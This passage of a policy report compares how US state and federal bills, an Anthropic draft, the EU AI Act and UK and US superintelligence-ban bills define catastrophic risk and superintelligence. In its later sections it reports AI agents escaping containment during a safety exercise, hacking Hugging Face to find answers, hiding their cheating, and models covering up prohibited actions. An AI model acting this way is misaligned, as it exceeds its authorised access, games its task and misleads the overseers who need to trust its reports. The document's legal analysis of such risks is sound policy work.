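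These numbers are low for a law about catastrophe. One airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, and under SB 53 even 51 serious injuries without a death would meet the threshold. OpenAI's framework sets a much higher threshold, so California law could classify a risk as catastrophic when the company's internal policy does not treat it as severe.

The law sets no numerical threshold for likelihood and no period over which to measure it. Suppose a company thinks its model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a million deaths. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, but the company still has to guess whether a court would call such a small chance "material".

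The harm must also arise "from a single incident". Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* applies this requirement to deaths and injuries as well as property damage, which makes more sense than applying it to property damage alone. A lawyer might argue for the narrower reading because the phrase comes straight after the property damage. But the list of pathways depends on the same phrase, so on that reading any 51 deaths would count, whatever the model had done.

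The incident has to involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The second pathway has a gap for attacks that people supervise. If criminals closely supervised a model while it attacked a hospital network and 60 patients died, the risk of such an attack would probably fall outside the definition because it would have had human oversight.

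Three exclusions follow. The first covers information that people can find in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. Excluding a model that repeats a textbook is sensible, but one that assembles scattered public papers into a working plan is a harder case. The second exempts lawful activity of the federal government, which would include lawful military use. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

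A separate term, "critical safety incident", determines what companies have to report. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also includes loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), if either kills or physically injures even one person, which is a much lower threshold. A model's deception of its developer to get round monitoring can also qualify, even if nobody is hurt, if it happens outside a test designed to elicit deception and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

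### The same numbers in other bills

New York and Illinois have enacted laws based closely on California's. Another Illinois bill, a federal bill and a draft by Anthropic use similar numbers, though not always for the same purpose.

| Text | Harm threshold | What the definition is for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 people or over $1 billion | Disclosure and reporting | In force since January 2026 |
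| New York RAISE Act | Same | Disclosure and reporting | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Closely follows California | Disclosure, reporting and outside audits | Takes effect in January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | 100 or more people or at least $1 billion | Limiting developers' liability | Not enacted |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Same as California | Disclosure, reporting and licensed assessors | In a House committee as of September 2026 |
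| Anthropic's draft | More than 50 people or over $1 billion | Deciding when the government may block a model | Never introduced; Anthropic has promised changes |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 while complaining that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the legislature then amended the act to align it with California's law, and that Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The definition of catastrophic risk in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now matches California's almost word for word, including the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. New York also specifies that a fall in share value is not property damage. Without that rule, a model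 that caused a large company's shares to fall might meet the definition.

The two states differ more in enforcement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The stricter duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, so a first fine could cost a developer at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

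Illinois adopted the same definitions in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the mandatory independent audit as the law's main addition.

#### The bill that OpenAI backed

SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, was a different Illinois bill. Cutinello reported from a Senate hearing that it was an initiative of OpenAI. The bill defines "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. The harm must come through one of two pathways, either the weapons in California's list or conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill has no separate pathway for a model that evades control, and the harm need not come from a single incident.

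More importantly, SB 53 imposes duties on developers for harms above the threshold, whereas SB 3444 would shield a developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, followed the protocol, and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Suppose a model acting alone does something that would be a negligent crime if a person did it, and seriously injures 99 people. The victims could sue the developer under ordinary law. If the model seriously injured one more person, the developer could be immune. Someone who wanted strict rules would therefore want a low threshold in SB 53 and a high one in SB 3444.

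The bill gave companies a reason to publish protocols, but several policy experts told Wired that it was more extreme than anything OpenAI had supported before (reproduced in Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). The Illinois Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May (BillTrack50, 2026). OpenAI has also endorsed the framework that the three states enacted. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI sees this framework as the basis of a de facto national standard.

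Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly set the threshold at more than 100 people and required only a "non-trivial" risk, whereas California requires a "material" one. Nobody seems to have derived the figures of 50 or 100 people from a theory of catastrophe.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the main federal bill in July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. The bill will lapse in early January, when this Congress ends, unless Congress passes it first. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's numbers but adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the first pathway. That addition could cover the supervised attack on a hospital network that SB 53 probably misses.

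The bill's drafters also removed the injury requirement from two of the reportable incidents. A developer would have to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model, but the bill does not define that phrase, which people use in very different senses. Reporting near misses is a good idea, but companies would need to know which ones to report.

A June discussion draft of this bill left out the single-incident requirement, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted, but the July version restored it.

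### Anthropic's draft and its critics

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

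The numbers match California's, but California uses them to decide when a company has to plan and disclose. It makes sense to set a stricter test for stopping a product than for requiring a report on it, but the word "imminent" is a problem. A developer might discover, just before release, that its model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen. The danger would be foreseeable, but if nobody was known to be planning an attack, a judge might well decide that it wasn't imminent. By the time an attacker appeared, people might already have copies of the model.

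The procedure would make blocking a model even harder. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He also thinks the draft would probably make such an order harder to get than under existing law, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

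Critics also objected that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects that they would compete to offer the least demanding audits at the lowest price. Another complaint was that the draft would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois without giving the Commerce Department power to set its own standards, so only Congress could correct the thresholds if they turned out to be wrong.

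One argument for involving a court is that an official could otherwise block a company's model for political reasons. Hashim attributes the design to Anthropic's experience of being targeted by a "capricious executive branch", and considers the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson first defended the draft as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would be revised. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other objections. The promised revision did not cover the test for blocking a model, where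 the definition matters most.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without specifying a death toll or sum of money. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the "most advanced" models. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market and be able to spread at scale through the value chain (the businesses that build on a model and their customers). The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

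Nobody could apply that definition by calculation, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A company may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model trained with less compute, using criteria such as its abilities and number of users.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show they comply, is more specific. Its chapter on safety and security lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. The first three closely resemble the American pathways, but the state laws have no equivalent of the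 fourth. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

#### What "most advanced" leaves out

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that the Act's definition of systemic risk is too narrow because it covers large-scale discrimination, manipulation and false information only when they come from the most capable models. Hospitals and banks might all depend on the same less capable model, and its errors would then affect all of them together. One of the paper's examples is the chatbot Grok, which produced intimate images of people without their consent at scale on the social network X. The harm depended more on Grok's connection to a large platform than on the model being the best available.

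The "most advanced" standard also changes as better models appear. A model that can help with a bioweapon today will keep that ability, but it may no longer match the most advanced models. The fixed compute presumption partly solves this problem, since a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations stays above the threshold.

The reference to the Union market also creates a problem because, read literally, it covers damage to elections or to people's rights only if that damage significantly affects the market. The EU bases much of its legislation on its power to regulate that market, and a court might read the phrase broadly. But a company deciding what to assess has a reason to prefer the narrow reading.

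Hacker and colleagues contrast the Act with financial regulation, in which systemic risk means the breakdown of a whole system, usually because one failure leads to others. They would judge AI risks by the scale of the damage, whether the harm is collective, whether it is irreversible, and how far it can cascade. These criteria would cover many harms that the Act misses, but they have no cut-off points, so two regulators could disagree about the same risk.

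#### A list without a definition

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, lists four categories of systemic risk but doesn't define the term. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which the Act calls very large, have to assess all four: illegal content, effects on fundamental rights, effects on civic discourse and elections, and harm to minors and public well-being.

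Critics of the platform law complain that its list of risks is open-ended and has no core definition, so political pressure and negotiation with the platforms determine what it means. Hacker and colleagues still think the law identifies systemic risks better than the AI Act does. A company can at least learn from a list which subjects it can't ignore, though not how much harm is too much. The four risks named in the Code of Practice serve a similar purpose.

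Most other governments have avoided the difficulty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, that have no leading AI developer of their own. Three-quarters of the binding instruments it identifies do not define general-purpose AI. Definitions were more common in guidance and strategy documents, "where precision carries the least consequence".

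### Compute as a stand-in for danger

The laws here that single out advanced models all use training compute, because a company can know the figure before it trains a model. SB 53 applies to anyone who has started training and "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations. In the EU, a company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold. Testing a model's abilities would reveal more about the danger, but that can't be done until the model exists. Large training runs are also expensive, so a compute threshold exempts most small developers and university laboratories.

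Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and ability. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, well below the American threshold and almost at the European one. Anthropic (2026) concedes in its June policy framework that dangerous models may eventually need less compute and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

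The FRONTIER Act would handle updates to its compute threshold badly, because it would tell the regulator to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency but allow it only to raise the number. Raising it would make sense as cheaper chips bring more harmless models over the threshold. But better algorithms will let dangerous models stay under it, and the regulator could not lower the threshold to cover them. The European Commission can amend its threshold in either direction and, judging by the American export controls on powerful computers, will have to.

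Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses after release. A company can make a model more capable by letting it work on a problem for hours instead of seconds, without raising its training compute. SB 53 does count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. A model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in its original training run and another 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning has a total of 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the legal threshold.

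A developer could also stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, or use a large model to generate training data for a small one. The small model might gain much of the large one's ability with far less compute. A recital in the AI Act addresses this by counting the computation used to generate synthetic data, but SB 53 does not mention such computation.

Outsiders would struggle to catch either trick because companies often keep their training figures secret. Schwab and colleagues had to rely on third parties' estimates when they judged that the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere were below California's threshold in July 2026. A regulator with the power to demand records could get better figures, but it would need some reason to request them.

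SB 3444 also covered any model whose compute cost more than $100 million. Anthropic's framework instead applies a lower compute threshold of 10^25, but only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI or more than $1 billion in annual research and development spending. That would cover more of the large companies' models but exempt small firms, including any that managed to build a dangerous model cheaply.

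Compute is a reasonable way to decide who has to test for danger, but a poor measure of the danger itself. The state laws mostly use it to decide who has to test, since a model above 10^26 operations counts as posing a catastrophic risk only if it also meets the separate definition of harm. The EU relies on compute more heavily, because it presumes that a model above 10^25 operations has the abilities that bring it under the rules on systemic risk.

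### Three invented disasters

The differences are easiest to see in particular cases. In each one, the model is above the compute thresholds unless stated otherwise.

| Text | 40 deaths and $900 million in damage | $10 from each of 200 million people | A slow loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three state laws | Below the harm threshold, but may be reportable | Yes, if it is one incident | No |
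| Illinois SB 3444 | No, so no protection for the developer | Yes, so the developer may be protected | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Below the harm threshold, but reportable as loss of control | Yes, if it is one incident | No |
| Anthropic's draft | No | Possibly, if it is imminent | No |
| EU AI Act | Probably | Probably, for an advanced model | Doubtful |
| EU Digital Services Act | No | Only through a very large platform | Partly |

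In the first case, a model escapes its developer's control and disables a city's hospitals and power supply. Forty people die, nobody else is seriously injured, and the damage comes to $900 million. The event falls short of both of California's thresholds, 50 people and $1 billion, and the law provides no way to combine them. If the two thresholds are treated as equally serious, each person counts as $20 million, so the deaths amount to $800 million and the whole disaster to $1.7 billion. Eleven serious injuries in addition to the deaths would have taken the event over the 50-person threshold.

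The developer would still have to report the event in California, because losing control of a model is a critical safety incident if even one person is hurt. If terrorists had caused the same deaths with the model's help, the duty would be less clear, because a lawyer could argue that a risk of more than 50 deaths had not "materialised" when only 40 people died. The harm is too small to count under SB 3444, so the developer would have no immunity if the victims sued.

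An attack of this kind would fit the EU's general definition of systemic risk, and the AI Act counts the death of one person as a serious incident. It is less certain whether the developer would have to report the attack. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the duty to report depends on a definition whose scope is unclear. The Institute thinks this uncertainty may be part of the reason OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach that one of its agents caused in Australia.

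In the second case, a model acting without human oversight steals $10 from each of 200 million people, or $2 billion in total. SB 53 counts intangible property, which should include money in a bank account, so the total is twice the threshold. If the model took the money in one attack on a payment company, the law would cover it. If it sent 200 million people separate fraudulent messages over a year, the developer could argue that there had been 200 million incidents of $10 each. Schwab and colleagues cite Gomez and others, who compared SB 53 with the AI Act and found that neither has a way to add up related incidents that are too small to qualify on their own.

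SB 3444 would avoid that argument because it does not require a single incident, but it would then protect the developer from the victims' claims. If the $10 losses came from an innocent billing error, none of the American texts would clearly apply, because there would be no theft, weapon or escape.

The AI Act suits this case better, since it refers to a model's reach and to effects that spread at scale. But if a cheap model well below the frontier carried out the theft, the same loss would probably not be a systemic risk under the Act. The Digital Services Act might apply if the fraud spread through a platform with 45 million users, whichever model wrote the messages.

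In the third case, companies, courts and governments spend twenty years handing decisions to many different AI models, until most people have almost no influence over how they live. No model commits a crime, helps with a weapon or evades control. SB 53 would not cover this case even without the words "single incident", because the harm matches none of the law's pathways and there may be no deaths or property damage to count. Anthropic's draft would not apply either, because the harm is never imminent.

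The AI Act refers to "society as a whole", but it covers only risks specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and this risk comes from how institutions use many ordinary ones. The platform law would require large platforms to assess their effects on elections and civic discourse, which covers part of the process but not what happens in courts or workplaces. Gomez and others also found that neither SB 53 nor the AI Act lets anyone escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible, and irreversibility is the main reason to worry about this risk.

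## Defining superintelligence in order to ban it

The American state laws let a company train any model if it plans for the dangers and reports serious incidents. In September 2026, legislators in London and Washington introduced bills that would make it a crime to build superintelligence. A court would have to apply the bills' definitions to something nobody has built yet, and a developer would have to apply them to its own plans before training a model.

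### How the word has shifted

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". An AI slightly better than people at everything would not qualify, nor would one vastly better at mathematics alone. The book is about what would happen if such a system existed, so it does not need an exact threshold. Bostrom also allows for a collective superintelligence, made up of many lesser minds working together. That would make a ban harder to enforce, because a company running a thousand cooperating agents could argue that each was a separate, legal system.

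Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives the usual meaning of superintelligence as theoretical AI that surpasses both current models and AGI. Kolt's definition is closer to AGI. In September, the day before two members of Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, President Trump told the United Nations that he would use the word for AI because "artificial" "makes it sound fake". He added that America was leading China "by a lot", which implies that superintelligence in his sense already exists.

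A proposal on the forum LessWrong is to use "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that could simply overpower humanity, and to keep "superintelligence" for weaker systems. That would help researchers talk to each other, at least until the meaning of the longer term drifts too. A statute can define "superintelligence" however its drafters like, so the drift need not affect who is convicted under it. But it may well affect how legislators vote, because Gizmodo is right that the word can mean humanity's greatest achievement or its downfall, depending on whom you ask.

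### Two versions of the American definition

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. The full text was not yet out (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026), but the sponsors published a summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Under the summary, a system would qualify as superintelligence if its cognitive abilities "match or exceed" people's in a "broad range" of domains or tasks, or if it could easily be modified so that they did. A system would also qualify if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

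One objection is that this wording confuses superintelligence with AGI. Most definitions of AGI describe an AI that matches people across most cognitive work, and a "broad range" might be less than most. There are serious arguments for banning AGI as well, but a legislator who voted for this wording might not realise that it bans AGI.

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September sets a higher bar than the summary did. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the first test as beating human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), also uses "exceeds" where the summary had "match or exceed". The second test now mentions the destruction of humanity as well as its disempowerment.

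Dropping "match" answers much of the objection, but the new test is still much easier to pass than Bostrom's. A system slightly better than people at 51 tasks out of 100 would pass the new test because it beats them at most tasks, while Bostrom's test would require it to be far better at nearly all 100.

A court would also need to know which people to compare the system with. Suppose that a model does better than a typical adult at 90 of the 100 tasks, better than a typical professional at 55, and better than the leading specialist at 15. It is a superintelligence by the first two standards but not by the third. The choice between domains and tasks can matter as much. If 60 of the tasks come from three domains out of ten, a model that wins only those 60 beats people at most tasks but in fewer than a third of the domains. (All these numbers are invented.)

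The second test avoids these questions because it doesn't depend on how clever the system is. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026), a software writer's blog post, suggests that a narrow model able to design a pathogen would arguably meet it. That seems doubtful, because the system has to be able to execute the plan as well as draw it up. It would also have to make enough of the pathogen, release it and defeat everyone's attempts to respond.

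#### Six precursor traits

The bill's provisions on any "superintelligence precursor characteristic" would affect companies soonest. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile but detailed article in a libertarian magazine, explains that the term covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. These include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

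The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of these traits, including deploying it only inside a company. It would also pause work on models above a compute threshold until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. A court could dissolve a company that broke the law, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

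### The British definition

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill on 8 September. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill's central definition, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, covers an AI system that could seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities as they carry out their functions. The bill doesn't mention cognitive performance.

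ControlAI's draft *UK ASI Security Bill* defines an AI system very broadly, as any system that can adapt its behaviour to inputs or to changes around it in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. That would include most machine learning, even spam filters, so separating dangerous systems from harmless ones depends entirely on the rest of the definition of superintelligence.

Defining superintelligence by its threat to national security works well in some respects. Nobody needs to settle what intelligence is, or which humans to compare the machine with. Sudden superhuman ability at chess or protein folding would not count, because neither threatens the state. British judges also have long experience with arguments about national security, though none with arguments about superintelligence.

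But the definition doesn't quite match the danger Sobel described. In Parliament, Sobel spoke of an entity that could improve and copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down, "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". The central definition includes none of these traits. It would cover a program that a hostile army used to shut down British air defences, even if the program had no general intelligence and did exactly as its operators told it. A government might want to ban that program too, but it would be odd to call it superintelligence.

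ControlAI has used other definitions. Sobel had earlier proposed an amendment to a different bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to let ministers order data centres to shut down in an emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment defined superintelligence as AI that can escape human oversight, destabilise international relations and "autonomously compromise national security". This would exclude the obedient program, because the system has to act autonomously and be able to do all three things. A third definition, in ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, is AI powerful enough to "outsmart, outdo and outcompete humans and humanity", which is much closer to Bostrom's.

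#### Why the government refused

More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September to ask him to support the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government had already declined. Its stated reason is that the bill is not the right approach. BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, a summary of a Guardian report, adds that the government is exploring other interventions for the future.

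Ministers gave an answer in the House of Lords in January that may explain some of the reluctance, although it came before the bill and before Burnham took office. According to Westminster Brief, the government's view was that people were still debating how to define superintelligence and whether it is achievable. The government may also have no settled view on the bill. By October, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found the government struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address.

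That month the government chose a route that doesn't require a definition of superintelligence. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, it tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Such discretion lets ministers respond to unforeseen dangers, but it also leaves companies with little idea of what they may build, an uncertainty that a clear ban is supposed to remove.

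Parliament had scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill for Friday 13 November. Backbench bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule, as Sobel's was, often get no debate on Fridays. Pinsent Masons calls it "very rare" for private members' bills to become law, and Sobel's has not. On 30 November Burnham called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", in the words of the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). His aim is close to Sobel's, but this wording would be a looser legal test than the bill, because people already disagree about whether an erratic chatbot is under control.

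### Is Claude Mythos 5.2 a superintelligence?

Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the strongest models of late 2026, is a useful test of these definitions. It is clearly not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because it judges new ideas poorly. Fable 5.2, the same model with more safeguards, also scored too low on Epoch AI's office tasks to qualify.

Under the 3 September wording, a prosecutor would have a reasonable case. The model matches people at a great many tasks, and the summary didn't say how many make a broad range. Under the phrase about easy modification, a court would also have to judge Fable by what Mythos can do if someone could easily remove Fable's safeguards.

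The wording of 23 September is harder to meet, and whether the model meets it would probably depend on which people it is compared with. The model might well outperform a typical adult at most written tasks, but it probably wouldn't outperform specialists. The ten-domain AGI score could not settle the matter, because its maximum represents only matching a well-educated adult. A court would need tests that measure how far a system exceeds people, across a much wider range of work than existing tests cover.

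The British definition is arguable in a different way. Leading models can clearly get round some human controls. Axios reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their task, and tried to hide their cheating. OpenAI also could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the company's highest level for cyberattacks. But serious damage to a country's security is much more than a break-in at one company, and the defence would point out that the break-in did not cause such damage.

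| Definition | Does it cover Mythos 5.2? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | No | Little; the gap is wide |
| US summary, 3 September | Arguably | How many domains make a "broad range" |
| US bill, first test | Probably not, against specialists | Which humans and which tasks |
| US bill, second test | Almost certainly not | Whether it could carry out a takeover as well as plan one |
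| US bill, precursor traits | Almost certainly | Little; one trait is enough |
| British bill | Arguably | What counts as serious damage to national security |

The precursor traits are the easiest case. Anthropic already places Opus 5.5, a weaker model, above its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Claude models have tried to cover up actions that their instructions prohibited, which is hard to call anything but deception. As for AI research, Reason cites a METR estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's own contribution. People could argue about whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but a system that automates research is covered even if it doesn't accelerate it.

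The sponsors seem to agree. Reason points out that their press release for the bill described today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". Ganglani writes that nothing on the market meets the definition, so the bill bans "a destination" and enforcing it requires forecasting. The two descriptions are compatible because Ganglani is discussing superintelligence itself, while Reason is discussing its precursors. The bill would ban superintelligence, which probably doesn't exist, and its list of traits would also ban most of today's leading systems.

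### Who would decide, and on what evidence

According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, advised by a board of experts. The bill would require companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. The summary doesn't include a test for superintelligence. In a prosecution, a jury would decide whether a system qualified, as it would under the British bill, which also relies on criminal offences.

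Juries need strong proof, which even a good test might not provide. Suppose that two models in every 100 can do what a ban is meant to prevent, and that a test catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. For every 100 models, it will flag an average of 1.8 dangerous ones and 4.9 harmless ones, so a flagged model has only about a 27 per cent chance of being dangerous. These figures are invented, but any test for something rare has this problem. A regulator that could refuse a licence would be right to stop a model with a 27 per cent chance of being able to overthrow a government, but a jury could not convict anyone on the same evidence.

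The American bill also punishes reckless violations, as Reason notes. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove less about an executive's state of mind, but would still have to prove that the system met the definition.

Sanders and Casar compare their penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Nuclear law relies on materials that inspectors can measure. Holding enriched uranium without permission is illegal whatever the holder intends, and a laboratory can test how enriched it is. Inspectors cannot yet, however, determine what a model could do to a government by measuring its weights.

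### The case for casting the net wide

The sponsors' argument for a broad ban starts from Sanders's statement, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders), that AI company leaders openly admit to losing control of a technology they only partly understand. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had been doing in July. A developer that can miss this in its own systems may also fail to notice when a model becomes capable of something worse, so a law that waited for proof of superintelligence could easily come too late.

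Sanders and Casar also say they are holding companies to their promises. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each said they would stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, but the sponsors argue that none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. Anthropic has delayed releases since the bill, but did so voluntarily. Some people in the industry support the ban. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

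This is a good argument for acting early but a weaker defence of this particular list. The ability to deceive humans is widespread in language models, so including it hardly helps a regulator identify which of them might lead to superintelligence. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' worry, declined to endorse the ban, and its chief executive called for "a more measured approach".

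ControlAI uses "precursors" to mean the tools, techniques, equipment and resources critical to developing superintelligence, which would include data centres, whereas in the American bill a precursor is a trait of a finished system. ControlAI notes that its precursors are often dual-use, meaning they have both ordinary and dangerous uses, so it wants to monitor and restrict them but ban superintelligence outright. It argues that a country gains from banning superintelligence even if no other country does, since an uncontrollable system threatens whoever builds it, whereas a domestic ban on data centres would be "unilateral disarmament".

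Both bills would have their governments seek an international ban, which their different definitions could complicate. A model that is illegal in Britain because it threatens the state might be legal in the United States because it is bad at most office work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides the full text of an example treaty that would prevent superintelligence only until developers can build it safely. A temporary ban also has to define safety so that people can tell when it ends.

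### Ability, effect or precursor

These definitions use three kinds of criteria. Bostrom's definition and the first test in the American bill compare the system's abilities with people's. The British bill and the second American test are based on what the system could do to the world. The list of traits describes signs that superintelligence is approaching.

| Defined by | Clarity | Coverage | Chance of acting in time |
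|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Good, once someone fixes the tasks and the human standard | Misses narrow systems that are dangerous; includes clever ones that are safe | Fair, since testers need a trained model |
| Effect | Poor before any damage | Closest to what people fear | Poor, unless courts accept simulations |
| Precursor | Good for some traits, poor for others | Very wide, including models now on sale | Best |

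No single column of the table is enough to decide which definition to use. Defining superintelligence by its effects makes the purpose of a ban clear, and it's the only approach here that would cover an AI with modest general ability that could still bring down a government. But the most convincing evidence that a system can defeat human authorities is that it has already done so. Any earlier evidence would come from simulations, where a capable system might behave differently.

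A drafter could use each approach for a different part of the law. The law could state its purpose in terms of effects, use a short list of measurable precursors to decide who needs a licence, and reserve prison for people who carry on after a regulator has ordered them to stop. That offence is easy to prove because the jury only has to decide whether the company obeyed the order. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a partly similar design. It bans toxic chemicals based on what people intend to use them for, and separately lists particular chemicals and precursors that governments must declare and inspectors can check. But chemicals are easier to identify than AI traits, and a list of AI traits would need revising far more often.

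Casar now favours a narrower measure, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said the bill should be a priority in the next Congress and might even attract Republicans, Reason reports. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Burnham has similarly warned that self-improving AI could take humans out of the loop. A ban on recursive self-improvement could take effect before anyone had built a superintelligence.

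Recursive self-improvement would still need a definition, and the September bill uses the phrase once without giving one. Ganglani observes that software that automatically searches for better training settings is already a weak form of it. Drafters would therefore have to say how much automation is too much, perhaps by copying Anthropic's threshold of a doubling in the pace of progress. They would also have to say whether the ban applied to a company reaching that threshold or to a model reaching it, since Anthropic judged in November that the company had reached it but its newest model had not.

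## Handling threats that have no agreed measure

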